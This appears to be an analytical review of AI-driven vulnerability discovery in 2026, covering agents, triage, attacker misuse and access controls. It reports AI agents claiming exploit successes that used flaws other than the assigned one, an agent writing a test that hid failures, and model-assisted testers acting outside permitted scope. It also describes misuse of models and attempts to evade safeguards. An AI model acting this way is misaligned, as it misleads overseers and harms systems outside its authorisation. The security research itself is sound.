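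Specialists can make fuzzers find logic bugs by giving them an oracle, a way to check whether an output is correct. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) demonstrates this on a library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. An old version of the library returned only the last letter of a four-letter text when the whole text matched the pattern. The usual way to catch such an error is to write a slow but simple second version of the program, run both on random inputs and look for different answers. matklad's small fuzzer found the bug after finding another one. matklad already knew which bug to look for, and admits that this makes the evidence weak. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026), a conference talk from September, applies the idea to site isolation, the browser feature that keeps websites apart.

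Model-assisted fuzzing found only one of the 21 bugs even when the model was given the broken rule, and the reason is less clear. The model may have written poor checks, or the fuzzer may never have generated the right inputs. Better checks or more computing time might have helped, but fuzzing would have needed to find far more bugs to match the two reading methods.

### Property-based tests written by an agent

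Property-based testing also combines a rule with automatically generated inputs. A programmer writes a rule that should hold for every valid input, such as that a sorting function must return a list in order, and the tool searches for an input that breaks it. Programmers use the technique less than ordinary testing, partly because good rules are hard to think of. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the rules.

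The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool for Python. It read the code and documentation, proposed rules the code should follow, wrote tests and ran them. If a test failed, the agent considered whether the program or the test was at fault. If a test passed, it checked that the test was meaningful. In one case, the agent noticed that it had written a test that hid any failure. The corrected test failed and revealed a bug.

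The agent examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports for $5,474, or $5.56 per report. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reports.

| Reports reviewed | Valid bugs | Valid and worth reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of 50 | 56% (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) | 32% (19% to 45%) |
| The 21 that the model scored highest | 86% | 81% |

Maaz and colleagues calculate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug by dividing $5.56 by 56%. This is probably too low for their experiment, because they sampled only from the 80% of reports that the model scored highest. If every report in the bottom fifth were wrong, only 45% of all reports would be valid, and each valid bug would cost about $12.40. Neither figure includes the time people spend checking reports. In their later account of the project, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based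 testing*, they say they paid three experts to review the most serious reports, which took an average of one hour per bug. They argue that a developer who knows the software could lower the cost by aiming the agent at the right places.

Even deciding what counts as a bug was difficult. The two reviewers' agreement before discussion was fairly low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31. The maintainers' responses to five selected reports show why. Three reports led to accepted repairs, including one for a function in the numerical library NumPy that sometimes returned negative numbers when it never should. A fourth repair was still awaiting a decision. In the fifth report, the agent had sensibly assumed that a function for calculating the date of Easter should always return a Sunday, but the maintainers replied that other days were intended because the function also supports an older calendar.

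This agent did far better than the model-assisted fuzzing in Anthropic's later test, although both combine a model's rules with generated inputs. But the two tests measure different things. The Python agent could report any bug it came across in 933 modules, and nobody knows how many it missed, so its test gives an estimate of precision. The task in Anthropic's test was to find 21 particular bugs, and false alarms weren't counted, so that test gives an estimate of recall.

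Most of the Python bugs are also not vulnerabilities. Keles (2026) filed more than 500 bug reports in a month, and suggests in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* that if billions of people have never run into those bugs, perhaps they weren't very important. This is a fair point about ordinary errors but a weaker one about security, because attackers look for rare cases on purpose.

### From tests to proofs

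Fuzzers and property-based tests can't show that a program has no flaws left, because there are always inputs they haven't tried. A formal proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, and here too a model can direct a traditional tool. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. A computer can check these proofs, unlike the informal ones in the 21-bug test.

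One such property is that a test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. A proof of this covers even the one input in four billion that a fuzzer would probably never generate. It doesn't cover longer inputs or logic bugs, so a library with a valid proof could still return wrong answers.

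## Checking what a model reports

In the Python project by Maaz and colleagues, experts needed about an hour to review each serious bug. Newer models find far more flaws, so checking them now delays the work more than finding them does. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) concludes from this that sorting through reports from strangers is about as productive as sorting through a model's raw output, unless the maintainers already trust the sender. As head of security for the programming language Go, Valsorda used to tell new colleagues that a vulnerability report deserved a prompt answer because it gave them insight they needed to protect users, but maintainers can now run the same models themselves.

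Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) likewise describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new limits on progress. Anthropic has an obvious reason to call finding bugs the easy part, since it has a bug-finding model to promote, but maintainers complain about the same limits.

### From a candidate to a fix

After a model flags possible flaws, people have to remove duplicates, reproduce each fault, confirm that it crosses a security boundary, rate its severity, report it and fix it before any software becomes safer. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is a large-scale example of this work.

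In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran groups of agents on the latest Linux kernel, using a model it had not yet released. The agents first narrowed the kernel's more than 40 million lines of code to the about 7% that matters for security and that a user with few privileges can reach. *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) gives the counts for the rest of the run.

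| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws, listed within 12 hours | 2,308 |
| Reproduced, in 30 hours | 1,724 (74.7%) |
| Working demonstrations that an ordinary user could take full control | 1,169 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities behind those demonstrations | 948 |

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the run cost $1,213,430 in model fees, or about $1,280 per vulnerability, including a patch for each.

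The last two rows differ because of duplicates. In the online shop, one unsafe function might lead to a report about the search page and another about the returns page, although a single repair would fix both. Removing duplicates early avoids reproducing the same fault twice, but sometimes the shared cause only becomes clear after tracing both reports. OpenAI grouped its demonstrations at the end and found that 221 (19%) were repeats.

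Reproducing a fault means triggering it on a separate copy of the software, which OpenAI's agents did in isolated virtual machines. Salvatore Sanfilippo, creator of the database Redis, comments in InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* that models increasingly do this step elsewhere too, and discard what they can't reproduce before a person sees it. The 74.7% is not quite the same as precision, because some of the 584 candidates that weren't reproduced may be real faults that depend on rare timing or particular hardware, and some of the reproduced ones may not matter for security.

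Even a working demonstration can mislead. In an earlier run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. Those flaws were real, but the demonstrations proved nothing about the assigned flaws and would still have worked after a maintainer repaired them. Markovic reports that OpenAI then tightened the agents' instructions and added an independent check that each demonstration uses the intended flaw.

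A fault crosses a security boundary if it lets someone do what the software should prevent them from doing. Suppose a strange date crashes the shop's website. This is a denial-of-service vulnerability if any visitor can enter the date, but an ordinary bug if only the administrator can, since the administrator can switch off the website anyway. Górny (2026), in *The next circle of security hell*, explains that the distinction is often hard to judge because many recent reports are about "performance bugs", and whether these are vulnerabilities depends on how other people use the software. Górny, a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo, finds some of the scenarios in these reports as contrived as complaining that a command line runs dangerous commands when its user types them.

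A threat model helps reviewers check AI findings because it records who might attack and what they should be unable to do. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check AI findings for open-source projects against each project's documentation and threat model before reporting them.

Severity determines which flaws to fix first. The usual scale, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10 and groups the scores into low, medium, high and critical. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* compares Mythos Preview's ratings of 27 published flaws with later ratings by independent scorers and the maintainers. The figures come from Echo, which sells security products.

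| Rating | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Later assessment | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 flaws, and Mythos Preview overrated 13 of them. It rated one flaw in Temporal Server, a program for running automated workflows, as critical. The maintainers scored that flaw 2.3, partly because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. Source code rarely shows who holds which credentials or how a company has set up the software, so a model may read the code correctly and still get the severity wrong.

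Finders normally report a flaw to the maintainers in private, so that they can prepare a fix before attackers learn about it. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes out sooner. Checking findings before reporting them can greatly reduce the number of reports. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, thousands of raw AI findings became 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

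The fix needs checking too, because it has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, interviewed a co-author of a study on how often AI-written patches succeed. The main result, according to the interview's title, is that half of them don't work. OpenAI has security researchers review all 948 patches from its Linux run, along with the demonstrations and proposed severity ratings.

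### Does the checked sample represent the rest?

Anthropic has published such counts for its scan of open-source software with Mythos Preview. The table shows the counts as of 22 May 2026, according to Help Net Security.

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Upheld as real | 1,726 (90.8% of those checked) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 |
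| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Fixed | 97 |

Some maintainers asked for findings without waiting for a review. The fourth row includes the 1,129 reports Anthropic sent them, so it is not simply a subset of the upheld flaws.

An upheld rate of 90.8% is much better than static analysers usually achieve, but it covers only 8% of the candidates. Echo warns that these probably weren't a random selection, and Anthropic's figures support the warning. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 (28%) of the 6,202 candidates that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. The rest of the 1,900 checked candidates, about 150, came from the 16,817 that the model rated lower, and make up less than 1% of that group.

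The rate could be biased in either direction. Reviewers may have started with the candidates that had the clearest evidence, which would make it too high. But the same subtraction suggests that about 94% of the lower-rated candidates they checked were real, although it is unclear how those were chosen. If only half of the 21,119 unchecked candidates were real, the rate for the whole collection would be 53%.

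Checking a random sample of 400 candidates would answer the question with fairly little work, to within about five percentage points at 95% confidence. Checking all the rest, at one hour each, would take one person more than ten years.

The review also shows that the model overrated real flaws more often than it reported false ones. Of the 1,752 checked candidates that it had rated high or critical, 1,094 (62.4%) deserved one of those ratings, 493 were real but less serious, and 165 weren't real. Anthropic applies that percentage to all 6,202 candidates with those ratings to estimate that the scan has found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This assumes that the unchecked candidates are as likely to be real and serious as the checked ones.

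The count of 97 fixes seems low for nearly 1,600 reports. Anthropic says that many reports were still within the 90-day period and that some projects fix flaws without announcing it, but it also acknowledges a shortage of people. High or critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, another 827 confirmed ones were waiting for Anthropic to report them, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The counts are more than six months old, so many more fixes have probably followed.

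Companies that repair their own code can work faster because they don't have to send private reports to volunteers and wait for them to find time. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

### Three models, 121 issues

Checking a model's findings doesn't show which flaws it missed. In November 2026, Echo published a test of how much one model misses that another finds, using Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Each model examined the same versions of three widely used open-source projects. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and faults that an attacker couldn't reach, 121 distinct potential issues remained. One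 of these appeared in all three models' findings, 20 appeared in two models' findings, and 100 appeared in only one model's.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much is still missing. Together, the models made

100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1 = 143

finds, or about 48 each, and any two models had an average of about eight in common. One model therefore found about 16% of what another found. If the models searched independently and all issues were equally easy to find, each model also found about 16% of everything there was to find. That would put the total at around 300 issues, of which the three models together found 40%.

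This estimate is too high if some of the 121 are false alarms that only one model raised, and too low if some issues are easy for every model, because the hard ones are then underrepresented. Echo submitted the 55 issues that the models had rated high or critical to automated testing, which confirmed 31 at high severity. The models disagreed widely about one issue in a JavaScript package. GLM-5.3 rated it critical, Mythos 5.1 rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour. After testing, it was rated low.

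Part of the difference between the lists may also come from chance. Mitchell doesn't mention repeated runs, and in the WordPress study by Neef and colleagues, some models found a flaw in one run and missed it in the next. To separate chance from differences between the models, Echo would have to compare three runs of one model with one run of each of three models.

Other tests give mixed support. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports that Claude Opus and Qwen 3.6 each did well where the other failed when they examined whole files. But in Snyk's test on 108 known flaws, other AI configurations found nothing beyond what Opus 5 and Snyk's analyser had found together. Lists of known flaws may favour issues that several tools can find, while an open search also turns up obscure and doubtful ones. All three companies sell security products, and Echo benefits if customers believe that finding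 flaws is only the first step.

Even with these doubts, a team shouldn't treat a clean result from one run of one model as evidence that its code is safe. Using a second or third model needn't cost much. The search cost $303 with Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3, so adding the two cheaper models raised the bill by 17%. Checking the longer list of findings is the larger burden, especially as Echo found GLM-5.3 the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit.

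### What maintainers receive

Maintainers began receiving more accurate AI reports in 2026. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," said Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior Linux kernel maintainers, as quoted by InfoQ. "Now we have real reports." Willy Tarreau, another maintainer, said that the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, most of them correct. That is roughly a twentyfold increase. Each correct report needs a repair, whereas maintainers can close a false one once they have spent time checking it.

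The curl project had less favourable results. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in May that besides the one low-severity bug, Mythos reported several false positives and another issue that the project considered insignificant (Axios, *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). When earlier tools have left few real flaws to find, false alarms will make up a high share of a model's reports even if it rarely raises them. The projects that have done the most work on their security may therefore get the least useful reports.

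Published false-positive rates vary. The security company Palo Alto Networks had a rate of about 30% when it used Mythos and two other models across its products, though Axios reports that the rate fell as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview and considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'.

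People also still send worthless reports. Górny writes that projects are "being flooded" even though nearly every bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws, has closed because of low-quality AI reports. Even if a project rejects a bad report, the reported flaw may already have a CVE number and an absurdly high severity score. Automatic scanners then raise warnings until the project changes something, and users complain.

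InfoQ reports that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had found several hundred possible crashes in the Linux kernel but was holding them back from the maintainers until he could validate them. Patch the Planet provides more people for validation. In its first week, dozens of engineers worked with 19 projects, and Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that this led to hundreds of discovered bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 public issues. The engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before a maintainer saw it, because the models still produced many false positives.

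Few open-source projects can count on that much help for long. Valsorda suggests that projects work out how to run models themselves in the automatic tests on new code. Developers could then check warnings about their own changes while they still remember the code, which should take less time than working through a stranger's report years later.

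## What the same capability gives attackers

Attackers can use the same models that developers run on their own code, so the capability is dual use, but some of its results help attackers more than others. A list of threats can help a team decide what to protect and an intruder decide what to try. A located flaw is also useful to both, since defenders can repair it and attackers can exploit it. A working exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of a flaw, mainly helps attackers, because a maintainer can often write the repair without one. However, it also proves how serious the flaw is, which is one reason OpenAI's agents built demonstrations for the Linux kernel. A patch mainly helps defenders, but it also shows roughly where the flaw was.

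Three kinds of evidence bear on how much attackers gain in practice, and they don't all support the same conclusion: what people can do with a model in experiments, what attackers have actually done, and what kinds of flaws AI finds.

### Penetration testers with and without a model

Penetration testers do the same work as intruders, but with permission, so experiments on testers are also evidence about attackers. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 40 people each had eight hours to attack identical copies of a test network. The researchers paired people with similar experience. One person in each pair, picked at random, worked with Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other had no language model. Testers could reach only the outer part of the network at first and had to break into it before going further.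 The researchers also ran the model once without human guidance.

| | People with the model | People without it | The model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings (average) | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Severity score (average) | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Made a finding in the inner network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | no |
| Actions outside the permitted area (total) | 505 | 8 | 73 |

Each finding is scored from 1 to 8 points for severity, with 8 for complete control of a machine. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the model had both a higher score and more findings. But the highest individual score, 158, went to someone without the model, while the highest with it was 135. The group without the model also made 16 findings that the other group missed, 11 of them of high or critical severity.

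For an attacker, the third row matters most, because companies tend to keep their valuable data in the inner network. The model alone outscored the average person who had its help, but it did not reach the inner network. That was only one run, but it suggests that an attacker with some skill gets more out of the model than one who lets it work alone.

The experiment may overstate the gap, because some of the testers without a model were probably missing a tool they were used to. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 95% had used language models for it in the previous year. On the other hand, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is not among the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers chose it partly because it seldom interrupts authorised tests with safety refusals. Real intruders also have to avoid being noticed, which the scores don't measure.

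The actions outside the permitted area are a problem for companies that hire testers, since they may affect systems belonging to somebody else. An intruder has no permission to exceed, so this limit doesn't apply to them. Four people were responsible for 87% of the 505 actions, but 15 of the 20 people with the model took at least one, compared with 2 of the 20 without it.

A beginner can also find a vulnerability with these models. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a real flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours, using two free models. One of the models suggested what kind of plugin to look at, and Otto followed its unfamiliar terms "like directions on a map". More than 40,000 sites had the plugin installed. Otto reported the flaw to a third party, which confirmed it within 24 hours.

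One success doesn't show how often such searches succeed, because people who search for six hours and find nothing rarely write articles about it. Still, the result isn't surprising, since every model in the WordPress study by Neef and colleagues found some of the known flaws, and many plugins have had less scrutiny than those it tested. Otto doubts that this flaw will cause nearly as much damage as the year's worst ones. An attacker would also have had to turn the flaw into a working attack and find victims, which may be harder for a beginner than finding the flaw.

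### What attackers have been caught doing

The largest count of actual misuse is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67% had used Claude to develop malicious software, while only 6.5% had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Most of the help therefore came before the attack itself. But this was changing, and the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

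Anthropic devised the rating itself, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also picked accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, so the percentages may not hold for all misuse of Claude, let alone of other models. A spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the highest possible rating. Its operators used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk accounts did. The campaign stood out because they had Claude carry out many stages of the attack in sequence and make decisions along the way.

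Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later cases, from December 2025 to August 2026.

| Attackers | Some of the results |
|---|---|
| A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted, and over 300,000 national identity records stolen from one government body |
| Suspected members of a data-theft gang | Data taken from about 200 customers of a single software company |
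| One French-speaking political activist | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organisations targeted, and several unknown flaws found in a security product |

Only the last case is mainly about finding flaws, the subject of the earlier sections. The group had Claude search for them around the clock, even while its members were away, and one search produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Attackers have to check such lists just as maintainers do, and this group tested its findings in its own laboratory. But attackers can stop at the first flaw that works, whereas maintainers have to deal with every correct report.

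According to Anthropic, none of the attacks depended on a method new to defenders. The model made familiar attacks cheaper and faster, while people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. The model's contribution is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the attacks without it. Anthropic also describes only the most notable of the attackers it caught. It found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so these cases show what people did with weaker ones.

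Other companies' models have probably helped attackers too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first exploit for a previously unknown flaw that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first and alerting the software's maker. Google does not think its Gemini model was involved. It has high confidence that AI was used, though the evidence is indirect: the exploit's code had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. The flaw was a logic bug, which fuzzers tend to miss. The report also describes strong interest among groups linked to China and North Korea in using AI to find flaws.

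Government agencies seem to offer little comparable evidence. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has confirmed attacks on two flaws in the programming language PHP. AI had helped researchers find those flaws, but the attackers may or may not have used it.

### The kinds of flaw that AI finds

Flaws found with AI are, on average, more useful to an attacker than flaws found by other means. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) compares the two groups. Half of the flaws probably found with AI allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine remotely. The share for other flaws is 26%, according to Markovic (2026) in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

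Google's risk ratings show a similar difference, but only between low and medium risk. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% for the rest. The remaining 3% in each group were rated above medium, so there is no sign that AI-found flaws are more often among the most dangerous.

Google thinks the difference largely reflects how people use the models. A company that pays for an AI search will probably aim it at important systems, where any flaw is likely to be serious, and human experts searching the same systems might find a similar mix. The comparison is also incomplete, because public records have no standard label for flaws found by AI and cloud companies often fix such flaws without registering them.

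### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

People who expect attackers to gain more point out that an attacker needs only one flaw, whereas a defender has to find them all. A small calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose ten flaws remain in a product after its makers have finished their repairs, and an attacker's model has a 16% chance of finding each one. That is roughly the share of one model's issues that another model also found in Echo's test. If the chances are independent, the probability that the attacker finds at least one is

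1 − 0.84¹⁰ = 83%.

But one flaw is often not enough to do serious damage. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, all 40 testers broke into the outer part of the network, but only 16 got further. A company can limit the harm from a flaw it doesn't know about by separating its systems, and a good threat model should recommend this.

The second argument is that patches arrive slowly. Google recorded 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a rise from 10.6 to 17.6 a month. Attacks on zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, rose from about 8 to 11 a month. If both counts cover the same flaws, attacks on flaws that were already public rose from about 2.6 to 6.6 a month, which is more than half of the total increase. Google says it is possible that attackers are using AI to turn published fixes into attacks.

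Finding a flaw with AI can start a race between attackers and the companies that need to patch it. An AI agent found a flaw in remote-support software in early 2026. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more groups followed within the week. In *Google*, Greig (2026) quotes the researchers, who attribute the year's rise to the rapid use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". A company that takes a month to install updates may be less safe for a while after such a discovery, even if the discovery helps everyone else.

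The two PHP flaws are a larger test of this argument, because roughly 70% of websites whose server language is known use PHP.

| Date in October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | PHP's maintainers reserve CVE numbers for the flaws |
| 17 | First reported attempts to exploit them |
| 21 | Patches come out, and dozens of sites go offline to install them |
| 26 | CISA adds the flaws to its list of those that attackers have exploited |
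| 28 | First successful attack on the test machines of the security company GreyNoise |

*Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that OpenAI, whose technology helped find the flaws, said that to its knowledge AI had found them before attackers did. The date of the first attempts comes from *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because researchers must have known about the flaws by 12 October. If they are, somebody either learnt about the flaws during the nine days before the patches or found them independently.

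Knowing about the flaws early was still valuable. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts about 209,000 attempts on the company's decoy machines between 21 and 28 October, of which two succeeded, both from the same address. Decoys are a poor guide to how many real servers attackers took over, but Alspach reports that the feared mass attacks had not happened by 27 October. The flaws were difficult to exploit, which gave website owners some time, though better models might shorten it.

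The third argument concerns old systems, and here the PHP case supports the pessimists. Arghire reports that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, the older branches get no official fix. Owners of servers on those branches have to upgrade, which can break a website that nobody has maintained for years. Until they do, publishing a flaw helps attackers more than it helps them.

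The first argument for defenders, that they have the source code, applies only to companies that keep their code private, since anyone can read the code of PHP or the Linux kernel. Keeping code private doesn't reliably stop attackers either, because the Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's cases found flaws in a security product by working from the finished software.

Early access to the strongest models is a better argument that defenders have an advantage. In November 2026, the security company Calif announced flaws in Java that it had found with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) reports that Calif had told Oracle, which owns Java, a month earlier, and then worked with government agencies from five countries and with Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft so that a patch was ready by the announcement. Attackers want such access too,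 and one criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. But the defenders' advantage lasts only until similar models become widely available, and its size depends on how well companies control access.

Defenders can also fix a flaw for everyone with one patch, while attackers have to break into victims one by one or in groups. Once the patch is installed, later attackers who find the same flaw have wasted their effort. This is the strongest argument for defenders, but it depends on people installing the patch. About 90% of the 500 largest US companies use Java, according to TechSpot, and updating every copy could be a major undertaking.

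The arguments partly concern different periods. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once developers use these models while writing it, but warns of a "critical window of risk" until then. So far, the 2026 figures fit the warning better than the prediction of safer code. The number of exploited flaws per month rose by two thirds from 2025, and that number matters more to victims than the percentage of flaws exploited. The percentage has not risen. By the end of August, 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026 had been exploited, compared with roughly 0.29% for 2025 (127 exploited flaws against about 44,000 new records in the US database), though the 2026 figure will rise as attackers exploit more of the newer flaws.

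On this evidence, defenders gain most before a flaw becomes public and attackers gain most afterwards. Organisations that can install patches within a day or two will probably benefit from AI searches for flaws in the software they use, but slower ones may be less safe than before, at least for the next few years.

### Threat models and confidential designs

All of this evidence concerns flaws and attacks. There appears to be no published case of attackers using a language model to produce a threat model from a system's design. Guru and colleagues describe no such use, although they sorted the accounts' activity by ATT&CK technique, and that catalogue has no obvious entry for such work. In the nearest case, the group linked to Russian espionage stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the product's architecture, parts and suppliers. The group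 seems to have wanted to learn about the technology rather than to list threats to it.

Attackers probably have less use for threat modelling than defenders do. They rarely have the system's design, and if they can reach the running system, they can test it directly. A generic list of threats adds little to what STRIDE and the public catalogues already offer. A team's own threat model is much more useful to an attacker, because it may record which threats the team has accepted or hasn't dealt with yet.

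It therefore matters who can read the designs that a team sends to a model provider. In Anthropic's cases, the weak points were customers and resellers, and the attackers did not break into Anthropic's own systems. Thieves took customers' access keys and login sessions. One group sold cheap access to "Claude", passed the requests to a different model, and stole the buyers' login details. A stolen key mainly gives the thief free computing, but a stolen login might also open saved conversations, and a dishonest reseller can read everything that passes through its service.

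A team can reduce these risks without giving up the model. Anthropic advises customers to buy access only through authorised channels and to guard their keys as carefully as the passwords to live systems. Teams should also check how long the provider keeps their text, and leave out passwords, addresses and customers' names, which a model doesn't need to list threats. They can usually leave out the product's name too. When Adamov and colleagues renamed their test applications, GPT-5 still covered most of the known flaws.

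Removing names doesn't hide the architecture. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, a third of the 159 people who used language models said that data and compliance rules limited their use of the models. A team that instead runs an open model on its own machines should first compare the result with a human threat model of a similar system, because most of the good scores for listing threats come from larger models run on a provider's servers.

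## Restricting access to the most capable models

If defenders gain most before a flaw becomes public, they benefit from getting the best models before attackers do. Since early 2026, AI companies have tried to give them this lead by releasing a model only to chosen organisations, adding safeguards to the public version, verifying security professionals, and leaving attack material out of training. More is known about the drawbacks of these measures than about how many attacks they prevent.

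### A head start for selected defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. In June, the company invited about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

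That figure is the number of flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. Nobody knows how many attacks the head start prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

Restricting access mainly disadvantaged defenders who weren't invited. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm with Mythos could offer its customers something that a rival without it couldn't. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work. Anthropic still chooses who gets access, but since 6 October any security team can apply, which ended an exclusive period of about six months.

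### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of Glasswing partners. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The public version depends on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for potentially harmful security requests and answers. A classifier often can't tell whether someone looking for a flaw owns the program or plans to attack it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and blocked more of them on Fable 5 than on any earlier model. At launch, the safeguards sent requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes people who never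 ask about security, so the share for a security team was probably much higher.

Outside security, safeguards can have very little effect on a model's performance. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards. The safeguards can fail, and Anthropic says that probably no model can be made fully resistant to people who try to get around them.

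A company can also give defenders a model's results without letting them instruct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how Claude Security customers choose code they own and Mythos searches it for flaws. Mythos returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested patches, and a person has to approve each patch. Customers can't ask for an exploit, but the list could help attackers as well as defenders, so the arrangement works only if customers own the code they choose. This may be the easiest way for a team without a security expert to benefit from a restricted model, though it requires an Enterprise plan.

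### Verified access for security professionals

OpenAI began testing verified access in February 2026. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a system based on identity and trust, with $10 million in credits for defenders. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic has a similar programme, which it expanded in October. The table gives OpenAI's terms as of mid-November and Anthropic's as of early December. Anthropic's terms come from its *Cyber Verification Program*.

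| Tier | Intended work | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Open to individuals and organisations on paid plans; identity check; decision normally within two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations only, up to 75 users; evidence of such work; background checks; two-week target, currently longer |
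| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations only, up to 25 users; review together with the US government; no target time |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, with fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Identity check; individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key |
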